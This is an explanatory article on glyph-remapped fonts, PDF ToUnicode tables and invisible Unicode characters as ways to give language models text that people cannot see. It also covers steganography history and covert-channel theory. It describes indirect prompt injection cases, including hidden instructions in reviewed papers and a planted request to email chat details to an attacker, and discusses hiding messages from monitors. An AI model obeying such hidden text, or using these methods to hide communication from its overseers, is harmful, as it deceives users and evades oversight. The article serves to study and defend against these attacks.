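# Glyph-remapped text as a covert channel, and hidden instructions in web pages that language models read

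## How can a page show a person one text and give software another?

Glyph remapping makes the text on a page look different from the stored text. Computers store each letter as a number, and a font supplies the picture shown for that number. A font can supply the picture of one letter for the number of another, and a file can declare one letter while displaying a different one. In either case, a person and a program can read different texts from the same page. The *rendered view* is the page as it appears on screen, and the *text view* is the characters that software extracts from it.

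Such mismatches existed long before language models, and they mostly troubled people who tried to search or copy from badly made documents. They became a security problem when people began giving web pages, contracts and job applications to language models, which often receive only the text view. Researchers study the problem with ideas from two older subjects, steganography and covert channels. Steganography is the hiding of a message's existence inside an innocent-looking object. A covert channel is a path for information that a system's designers did not intend or that its rules forbid. Whether glyph remapping fits the formal models of a covert channel is open to argument.

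### Characters, glyphs and fonts

The Unicode Standard gives the characters of nearly all the world's writing systems numbers called *code points*. The code point of a small c is 99, which programmers write in base sixteen as U+0063. A *glyph* is the shape that a font draws for a character, and each typeface has its own glyph for the letter c.

"Characters, not glyphs" is one of the ten design principles in the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter that explains how the Unicode Standard works. The standard assigns a number to the letter c, but font makers decide its shape, or glyph. According to the chapter, a font and its rendering process define "an arbitrary mapping from Unicode characters to glyphs". Fonts need this freedom to display real writing. An Arabic letter changes shape with its position in the word, the italic form of the Cyrillic п differs between Russia and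 Serbia, and many fonts join f and i into a single shape called a ligature. An Arabic font in the Nastaliq style may hold thousands of glyphs for a few dozen letters.

A table in the font file called the character map, or *cmap*, connects the character codes that software reads to the shapes that a person sees. Microsoft's OpenType documentation defines it as a mapping from character codes to a default glyph index, which is the position of a shape in the font's list of shapes. If the font has no shape for a code, the code maps to position 0, which holds a special glyph for a missing character. The table contains only numbers and doesn't describe what the shapes look like, so software that follows it can't detect when the code for c leads to a shape that looks like a d.

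*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a "malicious font" as one that maps one or more codes to glyphs that deviate from the original characters, such as a font that draws a "b" or a "c" for the code of "a". Taken literally, this definition also covers some legitimate fonts, so a mismatch between code and glyph is not by itself evidence of bad intent. Microsoft describes an encoding for fonts of ornaments and symbols that Unicode lacks. Some older applications stored those symbols as ordinary single-byte codes, so a letter in the file could appear as an ornament on the page. For new fonts, Microsoft recommends the Private Use Area, a range of code points to which Unicode assigns no standard meaning.

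### One word from the file to the screen

Suppose a web page contains a paragraph with the single word "cat". The browser receives the file as bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, the three letters are the bytes 99, 97 and 116. The browser reads the markup around them and builds the document object model, or *DOM*, a tree in which headings, paragraphs and links are branches and pieces of text are leaves. The word "cat" becomes a leaf on the paragraph's branch.

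The page's style rules then assign a font to that leaf. For each code point, the browser looks up the glyph index in the font's cmap, fetches the outline at that index, scales it and fills it in with pixels. Drawing the text does not change the leaf in the tree, which still holds the characters c, a, t. Page search, copying and screen readers all work from those characters, as do many tools that extract text for other programs.

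Now give the page a font in which three entries of the cmap point to different shapes:

| Stored character | Code point | Shape in an ordinary font | Shape in the remapped font |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | U+0063 | c | d |
| a | U+0061 | a | o |
| t | U+0074 | t | g |

The text view is "cat" and the rendered view is "dog". A search for "dog" finds nothing, while a search for "cat" highlights a word that looks like "dog". If the reader copies the word into a plain text editor, "cat" appears, because copying transfers the characters but not the font.

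A reader cannot tell from the picture alone which text the file holds. This font still draws d, o and g for their own codes, so a visible d may be stored as c or d, a visible o as a or o, and a visible g as t or g. Therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 stored strings look like "dog", including "cat", "cot", "cog", "dot" and "dog" itself.

The remapping also applies to every letter set in the font. If the whole page used that font, the word "attic" would appear as "oggid", and any reader would see that something was wrong. To look normal, the page has to use the remapped font only for the words it disguises.

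### Why "noon" cannot become "door"

"Cat" and "dog" are an easy pair because each has three different letters. A stored "noon" that should appear as "door" is harder. The two o's can stay as they are, but the first n has to look like a d and the last n like an r. The cmap holds one default glyph for the code n, so a single font cannot do both.

The general condition is short. Write the stored string as s and the string that should appear as v, with the same number of letters in each. One character map is enough exactly when, for every pair of positions i and j,

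sᵢ = sⱼ implies vᵢ = vⱼ.

A remapped font can't display a stored "noon" as "door", because the code n would need to appear as d in position 1 and r in position 4, and each code can have only one shape. It can display a stored "door" as "noon", because the codes d and r can both have the shape of n.

Real examples have the same problem. Tritium's *Noroboto* (2026), an article by a maker of software for legal documents, describes a contract in which people see the word "Maryland" and software reads "Delaware". Both names have eight letters, but the first a in the stored "Delaware" must appear as a y and the second as an a. The two e's must also appear as different letters, an a and a d. Tritium says that, in the worst case, such a replacement requires one new embedded font for each replaced glyph. A single word that uses several fonts is unusual, and someone who inspects the file can see it.

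This limit applies to the character map, not to fonts in general. The Unicode Consortium notes that a letter's final appearance may depend on its neighbours, as it must for Arabic and for ligatures, and fonts carry rules for this in addition to the default glyphs. A defender can use the noon/door condition to describe the simplest remapped fonts, but not to prove that a pair of texts is impossible.

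### PDF has two tables

On a web page, software reads the same code point that the font uses to look up a shape. A PDF page instead stores character codes that need not be Unicode. A font program inside the file draws a shape for each code, and software recovers the text from a separate table, called *ToUnicode*, which maps each code to Unicode text. In a PDF version of the cat/dog example, the font would draw "dog" and the table would map the same codes to "cat".

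Liu and Ming (2026) give a one-letter example in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*. A code in the file draws an "R", but its ToUnicode entry maps it to "A". The viewer does not use ToUnicode to draw the page, so the person sees R. Extraction software does use it, so it returns A wherever the code occurs. Liu and Ming point out that the PDF standard, ISO 32000, does not require the drawn text and the extracted text to agree. They do not call this a defect, since the format is older than the practice of feeding documents to language models, and drawing and extraction each work as designed.

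The noon/door clash also need not arise in a PDF, because each font defines its own codes, and two codes can map to the same character but draw different shapes. Legitimate fonts use this to offer plain and ornamental forms of the same letter.

The separation exists for practical reasons. According to clause 9.10 of the standard's 2008 edition, *Extraction of Text Content*, PDF readers sometimes need the meaning of text rather than its appearance, for instance to search, index or export it to another format. In some fonts the stored codes are only positions in the font's list of shapes, and without ToUnicode there would be no way to tell from the codes which characters they represent. A ligature needs the table too, because the single shape "fi" has to yield the two letters f and i. Liu and Ming add accessibility as a reason, since software that reads a page aloud needs the correct characters.

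*PDF files with embedded Chinese fonts*, a discussion on the mailing list of the PDF library Poppler, concerns documents in which the typesetting system LaTeX built a single Chinese character from pieces of several fonts. A table that maps one shape at a time can't describe such a character. For these cases, PDF has ActualText, which lets a file declare the text of a whole stretch of the page at once. Like ToUnicode, ActualText is independent of what is drawn, and Liu and Ming show that it can produce the same kind of mismatch.

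ToUnicode is optional, and text extraction often goes wrong without it. Under the standard, software should try ToUnicode first and then, for many fonts, look up the glyph names in a published list. If every method fails, the software may choose its own character code, so different programs can extract different text from the same file even when nobody intended to deceive. Hendall (2026), in *Why PDF/A's conformance level "b" fails machine reading*, an article on the PDF Association's website, describes documents that look perfect but yield an empty string, gibberish or, most dangerously in Hendall's view, plausible text with the wrong characters. Such errors also occur in plain Latin text. In *Joined "ti" coded as "Ɵ" in PDF* (2016), a thread on a Unicode mailing list, one reply suggests that the font itself may be the cause.

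Some archives hold their files to a stricter rule. PDF/A is a family of PDF standards for long-term storage. Its basic level, "b", guarantees only that a document will keep its appearance. Level "u", according to Hendall, requires every font to carry a ToUnicode table that maps all glyphs correctly. Nobody can tell the two levels apart by looking at the page. A program can easily confirm that the table exists, but checking that it is correct requires examining the shapes of the glyphs.

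### Messages for one reader only

The two views can differ in two directions. A *machine-only message* is in the text view but is invisible to a person looking at the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a paper about a detector for hidden text, reports one from an academic preprint. The preprint's authors hid an instruction for any AI system reviewing it to include the phrase "methodically considered" in its review. They wanted to find out whether reviewers were leaving their work to a language model.

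A *human-only message* is the reverse, text that a person can see but that is missing from the text view. Tritium made a confidentiality agreement in which people could read that the duties extended to "successors and assigns", but the software received meaningless codes in place of those words. Someone who asked a model about that clause might never learn it was there.

A substitution produces both at once. In the cat/dog page "cat" is machine-only and "dog" is human-only, and the same holds for Delaware and Maryland. The two directions are still worth keeping apart, because they break different promises. Liu and Ming write V(D) for the set of claims that a person can see in a document D, and Xₑ(D) for the set that software obtains with an extractor e. They then ask for two properties:

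- *Soundness*: Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- *Completeness*: Xₑ(D) leaves out nothing in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task.

A claim is material if it would change the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. A page breaks soundness if it gives a material claim only to software, and completeness if it shows one only to people. This definition excludes harmless differences, such as a ligature that comes out as one odd character in a word that is still recognisable.

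Fonts are a later and more elaborate way to send messages that only software reads. Murray lists simpler ones: text in the same colour as its background (the most common), text too small to notice, text positioned far outside the page, and text with the web style "display: none", which stops the browser from drawing it. In each case the words stay in the file, where software can find them, but a person looking at the screen would not see them.

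These methods leave traces in the formatting. A program can look for them by comparing the text's colour with the background, or by checking its size and position, without knowing what any letter looks like. Remapped text can have a normal size and colour and sit in the middle of a paragraph, where a person sees different words from the ones software reads. Liu and Ming similarly note that filters that strip hidden text from PDFs have nothing to remove when the visible words themselves carry a false declaration. The two approaches can overlap, since a font may also contain blank shapes. Murray built a font in which every character leads to an empty glyph, as a test case for the detector.

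### What a language model receives

Much of the interest in machine-only messages comes from *indirect prompt injection*, an attack in which somebody places instructions in content that a language model will read while doing a task for someone else. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and argued that models which fetch outside material blur the line between data and instructions. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a sentence addressed to the model, the model may treat that sentence as one of its instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's conversation. Greshake and colleagues tried this with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser, and found that instructions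 on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. Murray describes another early case, from March 2023, in which a man named Riedl put white text on his personal web page and caused Bing to return false information about him.

Injected instructions can also work when they are visible, but hiding them keeps the user from noticing. The text that software reads can also differ from what the person sees without containing an instruction. Liu and Ming used ordinary claims in their own tests, and they treat whether a model obeys a planted command as a separate question. The Maryland contract contains no instruction to the model, which gives the wrong state because that state appears in the text it received.

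A font can do this because the *reading pipeline*, the software that turns a page or file into the model's input, often ignores fonts. A common kind of pipeline extracts the characters and cuts them into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number. "Cat" yields the same tokens whether the page draws it in Times, in a font of ornaments or in the font that makes it look like "dog". Some pipelines also pass along the page's markup, so the model may see that the page uses a custom font, but it can't tell from the font's name which shapes the font draws. When Xiong and colleagues used remapped fonts to put instructions into pages and PDFs, the models they tested sometimes followed those instructions.

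A pipeline can also take a picture of the page and either extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR) or give the picture to a model that accepts images. The input then comes from the rendered page, so the model receives the word "dog" if the recognition works.

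## How have typefaces and letter shapes been used to hide messages?

People hid messages in the look of printed text for centuries before anyone remapped a font. Usually the sender and receiver share a secret method, and everyone else sees an ordinary page. Some methods change the shapes or positions of letters, and others add or swap characters in ways that are hard to see on screen. Glyph remapping changes only which shape the font displays for each character code, so each stored character and each visible shape is normal on its own.

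### Bacon's two typefaces

In 1605 Francis Bacon described a cipher that hides a message in the choice between two typefaces. The writer first turns each secret letter into a group of five a's and b's, so A becomes aaaaa and B becomes aaaab. There are 2⁵ = 32 such groups, more than enough for the alphabet. The printer then sets any text, using one typeface for each a and the other for each b.

The word "house" can hide the letter D:

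| Cover letter | h | o | u | s | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typeface | plain | plain | plain | italic | italic |
| Code | a | a | a | b | b |

Francis Bacon's cipher hides each letter of a message in five letters of cover text by setting each of the five in one of two typefaces. With roman and italic type, "hou*se*" hides the letter D. Hiding "dog" takes 15 cover letters, for example "the *br*e*ad* i*s* fr*es*h". Italics are easy to spot, so a real message needs two typefaces that look much more alike.

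Each cover letter carries one bit, a choice between two options. The code doesn't depend on the words of the cover text, so the sender can write about anything. For the same reason, anyone who retypes the page in one typeface erases the hidden message, even if they copy every word correctly.

### Moving lines and words

In the early 1990s, publishers feared that electronic documents would be too easy to copy. In *Electronic Marking and Identification Techniques to Discourage Document Copying*, Brassil, Low and colleagues (1994) at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed giving each buyer a copy with slightly different spacing, so that the spacing in an illicit copy would identify the original buyer.

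In *line-shift coding*, the publisher moves whole lines of text up or down. Brassil and colleagues left every other line of a paragraph in place and moved the lines between them, up for one bit value and down for the other. They moved at least 19 lines on each test page, enough for 2¹⁹ = 524,288 different marks. The page-description language PostScript let them place text in steps as small as 1/720 inch, but ordinary office laser printers could resolve only about 1/300 inch.

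The decoder compares the gap above a moved line with the gap below it. Suppose the lines normally sit 12 points apart and one moves down by 1/300 inch, or 0.24 points. The gap above grows to 12.24 points and the gap below shrinks to 11.76, so the two differ by twice the movement. If a photocopier enlarges the page slightly, both gaps grow in proportion, so the comparison still works. Brassil and colleagues printed marked pages, copied them on a heavily used office photocopier, scanned the copies and measured the gaps. They report that identification remained highly reliable.

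*Word-shift coding* moves words sideways. The publisher narrows the widest gap in a line and widens the narrowest by the same amount, so the line stays the same length. Readers are less likely to notice this than shifted lines, because justified text has uneven gaps anyway. But decoding it requires the original spacing, whereas shifted lines can often be decoded without the original. A third method, *feature coding*, lengthens or shortens the upright strokes of letters such as b, d and h by a pixel or more. It can hold more data, since many words contain two or more such strokes. Brassil and colleagues accepted that a skilled opponent could detect any of these marks and try to remove them, but they aimed to make removal take more effort than buying the document.

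### FontCode

Line-shift coding hides about one bit in every two lines. *FontCode* (Xiao, Zhang and Zheng, 2017) describes a system that hides more than one bit in each letter by giving it one of many slightly different shapes. The system can provide an invisible replacement for the barcode on a poster, or a document signature that survives printing. Earlier methods for Microsoft Word hid data by switching between similar-looking fonts, much as Bacon did, but converting the document to another file format could erase the message.

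FontCode gets its shapes from a model that Neill Campbell and Jan Kautz published in 2014. The model learns from a collection of existing fonts and produces a two-dimensional map for each character. Each point on the map for "a" represents a possible shape of that letter, and neighbouring points have nearly identical shapes. To make a variant of the Times New Roman "a", FontCode picks a point close to the original letter's point and draws the corresponding shape.

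A useful variant has to look the same to people but different to the decoder. To find such shapes, Xiao and colleagues sampled 400 points around the standard letter and showed pairs of them to online raters, about 200 per character, who chose the shape closer to the original. The researchers turned these choices into a similarity score between 0 and 1 and kept the shapes that scored above 0.85. They then trained small neural networks to tell two variants apart, and treated a pair as too similar if the network was right less than 95% of the time. They kept the largest set in which no two shapes were too similar. They tested this set on both computer-drawn letters and photographs of printed ones, and dropped any shape that the network recognised less than 90% of the time. The remaining shapes form a *codebook*, a numbered list of variants for each letter, so a letter with 16 variants can carry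 any number from 0 to 15.

To read a message from a photograph, the decoder first runs OCR to find and identify the letters. It crops each one, converts it to black and white and scales it to 200 by 200 pixels. A neural network trained for that letter in that font then estimates how likely each variant is, and the decoder picks the most likely one. A vector file stores outlines instead of pixels, so the decoder can compare the outlines directly.

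### How FontCode corrects mistakes

A single misread letter corrupts several bits at once, so the system must be able to correct errors. Standard error-correcting codes are a poor fit because they are designed for symbols that all have the same number of possible values, and letters have different numbers of variants. Xiao and colleagues instead used the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders after division by several divisors, provided that no two divisors share a factor and the number is smaller than the product of the divisors.

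FontCode works with blocks of five letters. Suppose the five letters in a block have divisors 7, 9, 11, 13 and 16. The block can store any number below 7 × 9 × 11 = 693, the product of the three smallest. To store 500, the encoder divides it by each divisor and gives each letter the remainder:

| Letter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Remainder of 500 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

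Any three correct remainders determine the number, so two of the five are spare. If the decoder misreads the fourth letter as 9, it gets 3, 5, 5, 9, 4. No number below 693 leaves all five remainders. The number 500 matches four of them and every other candidate matches at most three, so the decoder returns 500.

When two letters are misread, several candidate numbers may match the decoder's readings equally well. FontCode then uses the neural network's probabilities to choose the most likely one. Xiao and colleagues report that this recovered every block with up to two errors in their photographs, but it is not mathematically guaranteed to work. If the decoder misreads the third and fourth letters both as 8, it obtains 3, 5, 8, 8, 4. It would then return 437, which matches four of these values, instead of the correct number, 500, which matches only three.

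The example block holds nine whole bits, or 1.8 per letter. For text with typical English letter frequencies, Xiao and colleagues calculated an average of 1.77 bits per letter with error correction included. A 128-bit checksum, a short number that changes if someone alters the document, therefore fits into about 73 letters.

### Accuracy on screen and on paper

Decoding a hidden message from a vector file is exact. Xiao and colleagues photographed printed letters under five lighting conditions, and their neural networks recognised the variants of every character more than 90% of the time. On rendered images of text, accuracy depended on the letters' height in pixels.

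Even 90% accuracy per letter would be too low without error correction. If errors are independent at that accuracy, about 92% of five-letter blocks contain at most one error and 99% contain at most two. A 128-bit checksum needs 15 blocks. All 15 would have at most one error only 28% of the time, but at most two errors 88% of the time, so much of the system's reliability on paper depends on correcting a second error in a block.

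FontCode also depends on the OCR software. If the software mistakes one letter for another, the number hidden in that letter is lost and the rest of the message may be unrecoverable. The decoder fails if part of the text is covered, because it has to know where each block begins. As with Bacon's cipher, retyping the text erases the message.

Later systems are designed to work with worse photographs. *FontGuard* (Wong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generates a complete altered font for each pattern of bits by changing the style features inside a font-generating model. Each test document hid 1,000 bits, one per character. In 12-point Times, the decoder recovered 98.8% of the bits from screenshots, 82.5% from photographs of printed pages and 77.9% from photographs of a screen. At 32 points, it recovered more than 95% from both kinds of photograph. The alterations are hard to see. Asked which samples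 were difficult to tell from the original, 24 regular readers of Chinese picked FontGuard's 51.8% of the time and an unaltered copy 58.5% of the time.

FontGuard can also put up to four bits in a character. In photographs of a screen, however, accuracy for one Chinese font fell from 91.6% at one bit per character to 62.4% at four, where guessing would give 50%. If bit errors are independent, Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives about 0.58 usable bits per character at the one-bit setting and 0.18 at the four-bit setting, so the four-bit setting would convey less information through the camera.

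*TRACE* (2026) describes a system that hides a bit in a letter by moving the end of one stroke. The decoder measures the distance between the stroke's end and a reference point elsewhere in the letter, and reads 1 if it exceeds a set threshold and 0 otherwise. It needs no codebook, so it also works on handwriting and previously unseen fonts. In 12-point Times New Roman, it recovered 92.5% of the bits from screenshots and 90% from photographs of print. At larger sizes and in other English fonts, it recovered up to 100% from photographs of print. Both this system and a related one, *CoreMark* (2025), leave a letter unchanged if its shape already matches the bit it should carry.

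The main advances in these newer systems are in handling unfamiliar fonts, poor photographs and text that the software has cropped badly. TRACE carries less data than FontCode, with one bit per letter before any error correction, compared with FontCode's 1.77 after it. Neither Wong and colleagues nor TRACE's developers tested FontCode itself.

### Characters that leave little trace

None of the methods so far change the stored characters, so software that extracts the text gets only the words a person reads, not the hidden message. Other methods hide the message in the stored characters without changing how the text looks.

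*Zero-width characters* take up no space on the line. They have legitimate uses, such as controlling how letters join in Indic scripts or binding several emoji into one. But two different zero-width characters can stand for 0 and 1, and a string of them between two visible letters can spell out a message. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) notes that these characters are easy to find with a hex editor, a program that displays a file's raw bytes.

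Unicode also has invisible *tag characters*, one for each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. Another 256 characters, called *variation selectors*, are meant to change the form of the character before them. According to *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025), they have no visible effect after an ordinary letter. Because there are 256 of them, a single selector can carry eight bits, as much as eight zero-width characters that each stand for 0 or 1.

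Whether a character is invisible depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 of Unicode's control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style data file. Of these, 130 left no visible trace in any of the three, though the paper warns that some could still appear as symbols or gaps in other browsers and editors.

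*Look-alike letters*, or homoglyphs, are visible on the page, but readers mistake them for other letters. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а have different code points and, in most fonts, the same shape. A writer can hide one bit in each letter that has a twin like this by choosing which of the two to use. In "cat", the c and the a have Cyrillic twins and the t does not, so the word can hold two bits. A search for "cat" fails if either letter is Cyrillic. The font displays the text correctly, since a Cyrillic а is supposed to look like a Latin a.

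Some writing systems have more look-alike characters than others. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) measures how much data can be hidden with look-alike and zero-width characters in different languages. Some scripts have room for much less, so tools that use these characters to mark a text's origin protect some language communities less than others.

Printing removes the invisible characters, and a printed Cyrillic а looks like a Latin a. Retyping the text removes both. Copying and pasting usually preserves them, so they could carry instructions to a language model.

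### Do models read invisible characters?

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a harmless instruction to reply with a particular wrong answer, hidden in either zero-width characters or tag characters. A model counted as following the instruction only if it gave the hidden answer and not the correct one. Graves varied whether the model had a tool for running Python code and how much it was told about the hidden message, from nothing to full rules for decoding it. The experiment produced 8,308 answers.

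| Condition | Share of answers that followed the hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| No hints, no code tool | At most 1.1% for any model |
| Code tool, no hints | 0–11%, depending on the model and characters |
| Code tool and hints | Near zero to 100%, depending on the model and characters |

The differences between models were large. With the code tool and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of these, but followed about 70% of those written in zero-width characters. Graves suggests that the two companies' models may tokenize the characters differently, but did not test this.

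The high figures measure whether a model can decode a message once it has been told that one exists. The hints were in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer gives the model, and an attacker who controls only a web page normally cannot write to it. The tests without hints are closer to that attacker's situation, and in those the attack mostly failed. Access to a code tool still raised the risk, because a model that investigates strange characters can write a short program to decode them.

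### Codes and shapes that disagree

A remapped font removes the decoding step. In the cat/dog example, a language model receives the ordinary letters "cat" and can use them like any other text, without a codebook, hint or code tool. A search for unusual characters finds nothing, because "cat" contains none. The visible letters can also have standard shapes, so examining their outlines for tiny alterations will not reveal any.

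The example font displays eight different stored strings as "dog", so those three letters can carry three hidden bits. With enough fonts, any of the 26 letters can be stored behind any visible one, which raises the capacity to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits per letter. That is enough to hide a second text as long as the visible one. FontCode, by comparison, needs more than four cover letters to carry one hidden character in the usual eight-bit form. However, anyone who reads both the stored and visible texts can discover that they differ without knowing any secret.

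The three techniques also fail in different ways. A FontCode message survives printing, but switching the page to an ordinary font erases it. Printing a remapped web page loses the hidden word "cat" and keeps only "dog", while switching the page to an ordinary font makes "cat" appear on the screen.

| | Altered shapes and positions | Invisible and look-alike characters | Remapped glyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
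| **A person sees** | The cover text, very slightly altered | The cover text | One text ("dog") |
| **A text parser gets** | The cover text, with no message | The cover text with extra or swapped characters | Another text ("cat") |
| **Capacity** | From about one bit per two lines (line shifts) to 1.77 bits per letter (FontCode) | No fixed limit for invisible characters; about one bit per letter with a twin | Up to about 4.7 bits per letter |
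| **Retyping what is visible** | Destroys the message | Destroys the message | Destroys the stored text |
| **Printing** | Message can survive | Destroys the message | Destroys the stored text |
| **Changing the font** | Destroys messages in letter shapes | Message survives but may become visible | On a web page, exposes the stored text |

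## Is glyph remapping really a covert channel?

Glyph remapping usually isn't a covert channel under the strict definitions. Computer scientists coined the term for programs that leak data through paths nobody meant for communication, and the text of a web page exists to communicate. Glyph remapping is closer to steganography, because an inspector can approve a page without seeing everything it carries. But in steganography the receiver normally expects the message and holds a secret that reveals it, while a language model can read the hidden message in a remapped page without being told to look for it and without a secret. The absence of a secret helps defenders, since good steganography is hard to detect mainly because the inspector lacks the secret.

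### Lampson's leaking program

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the term "covert channel" in discussing a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer wants the results but does not want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. Unlike a faulty calculation, which produces wrong answers, a leak generally leaves no evidence.

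Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- *Storage channels* are places such as files, which the program can write to and its owner can read later.
- *Legitimate channels* serve another purpose, such as the bill for using the program. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode a few bits of the customer's data in it.
- *Covert channels* are "not intended for information transfer at all". A program can vary how hard it works the computer, for example, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed.

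In this scheme a remapped web page most resembles the bill, because its author publishes text as normal but uses it to carry something extra. The direction also differs, since Lampson's data leaks out of a confined program to its owner, while a remapped page brings text in from an outsider. An outward leak can follow. In one of Xiong and colleagues' set-ups, the hidden text contained a request for the model to email details from the user's chat to the attacker. That email is the kind of leak Lampson feared, but the font only delivered the request.

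The meaning of the term later shifted. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* counts storage channels as covert and treats Lampson's legitimate channels as examples of "information hiding". For Millen, a covert channel connects two processes that are not permitted to communicate at all. For instance, a process with access to secrets might fill a shared disk quota so that a process without access can notice that the space has run out. In information hiding, the two parties may communicate, but a censor restricts what they communicate about. A model is normally allowed to read the web page its user asks about, so a remapped page belongs with information hiding.

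The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's current glossary definition of a *covert channel* requires "two cooperating entities" that transfer information in violation of a system's security policy. A model that comes across a remapped page is not cooperating with the page's author in this sense, even if it then follows the author's instructions.

Under a looser definition, a covert channel is any unintended or forbidden path for information, which can include remapped pages. It then matters which rule the page breaks. The PDF standard does not require extracted text to match what the page displays. Liu and Ming instead point to an assumption in the software that feeds documents to models, that the extracted text reflects what the user sees. The software does not enforce this assumption. If a company made it an explicit rule for its own documents, a remapped contract would break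 it.

### The prisoners and the warden

The standard model of steganography is the *prisoners' problem*, which Gustavus Simmons formulated in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden reads every message and allows only innocent ones, so the prisoners must hide their escape plan in messages that look harmless.

*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that Simmons used the story to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms control treaties. A sensor might be allowed to report the number of missiles but not their location, so each country had to work out how the other's sensors could send forbidden data without its own inspectors noticing.

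*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how a message can pass a complete inspection and still carry a secret. The inspector can decrypt every message and confirm that it contains only the agreed text. But the sender secretly has two encryption keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, and the message decrypts to the same text whichever key the sender uses. The receiver knows both keys, works out which one the sender used and learns one extra bit.

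Remapped fonts share part of this structure, since a person who sees "dog" cannot tell which of the eight possible strings is in the file. But anyone can find the stored "cat" by copying the word, whereas Simmons's inspector cannot read the extra bit without the secret keys, even with the entire encrypted message.

A *passive warden* monitors the traffic and raises an alarm if it finds something forbidden. An *active warden* alters the traffic to remove any hidden messages, including ones that nobody has detected. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a wartime-style postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The reply was "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the exact word had carried a message. For web pages, a program that flags suspicious fonts is a passive warden, and one that replaces every font before anyone reads the page is an active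 warden.

### Who is who on a remapped page

The author of a remapped page is the sender. The other two roles depend on which reader the message is for:

| Role | Prisoners' problem | Machine-only message | Human-only message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | One prisoner | The page's author | The page's author |
| **Receiver** | The other prisoner | The language model | The person reading the page |
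| **Warden** | The prison warden | The person, or a filter that checks the page's image | The model, or a filter that checks the page's text |
| **Does the receiver expect a message?** | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| **Secret needed to read it** | A key | None | None |

The experiments in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) fit the third column. An author hides an instruction in an academic paper for a model that will review it, and a person who opens the PDF sees harmless text, such as a copyright notice, in the same place. That person acts as a warden, probably without knowing it, and approves a document containing an instruction they can't see.

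The prisoner analogy doesn't fit the receiver. A prisoner would lie to the warden about a hidden message, but the company that runs a language model usually has no reason to protect the author of a remapped page. The company can save the text the model received and let the user or a filter inspect it. The saved text is better evidence than the model's description of what it received, which might be inaccurate if the model has followed a hidden instruction.

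An even bigger difference is that glyph remapping has no secret key. Anderson and Petitcolas adopt the rule from cryptography that one should assume the warden knows the method, so that only the key protects the message. They mention a story from Herodotus in which the Greeks received a warning written underneath the wax of a writing tablet. A warden who knows that trick can scrape off the wax, and a warden who knows about remapping can look at the page's stored text.

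Two parties can communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. In the *public-key steganography* that Anderson and Petitcolas describe, the sender encrypts a message with the receiver's public key and hides the result in an innocent object. Anybody can extract the hidden data, but it looks random, and only the receiver can decrypt it. This still depends on a private key that the warden lacks, whereas neither reader of a remapped page has such a key.

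The font file connects the stored text to the visible text, as a key would, but it comes with the page, so the warden has it too. The receiver of a machine-only message does not need it. The font works more like a key when the message is human-only, because the person could not read the words without it. The browser applies the font automatically, while a filter that examines only the stored text ignores it.

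One newer definition of steganography does not require a secret key. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) compare how much a message helps two agents with similar abilities, only one of whom can decode its hidden content. They call the difference the *steganographic gap* and count a message as steganographic if the gap is positive.

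Suppose the task is to name the stored string behind "dog" from a list of eight equally likely possibilities. Someone who knows only the list has a 12.5% chance of guessing correctly, and looking at the picture doesn't improve it. Reading the text view raises the chance to 100%. The gap between a model that reads the text and a person who sees only the picture is therefore 87.5 percentage points, but it falls to zero if the person opens the file. This stretches the definition a little, since Anwar and colleagues had in mind an observer who sees the whole message but does not know the code. The example does show that whether a remapped page is steganographic can depend on whether the inspector reads the stored text.

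### How Cachin measures hiding

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the passive warden's job as a statistical test. The warden sees a message and has to decide whether it is an ordinary one or contains something hidden. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an ordinary message is x, and P_S(x) the probability that a message with hidden content is x. Cachin measures how far apart the two distributions are by their *relative entropy*, also known as divergence:

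D(P_C‖P_S) = Σₓ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

If the distributions are identical, the divergence is 0 and the warden learns nothing from the message. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure. A larger divergence allows more reliable detection.

For a small example, suppose half of all ordinary letters mention the weather, but three quarters of letters with hidden messages do, and the letters are otherwise alike. The divergence is

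0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.21 bits.

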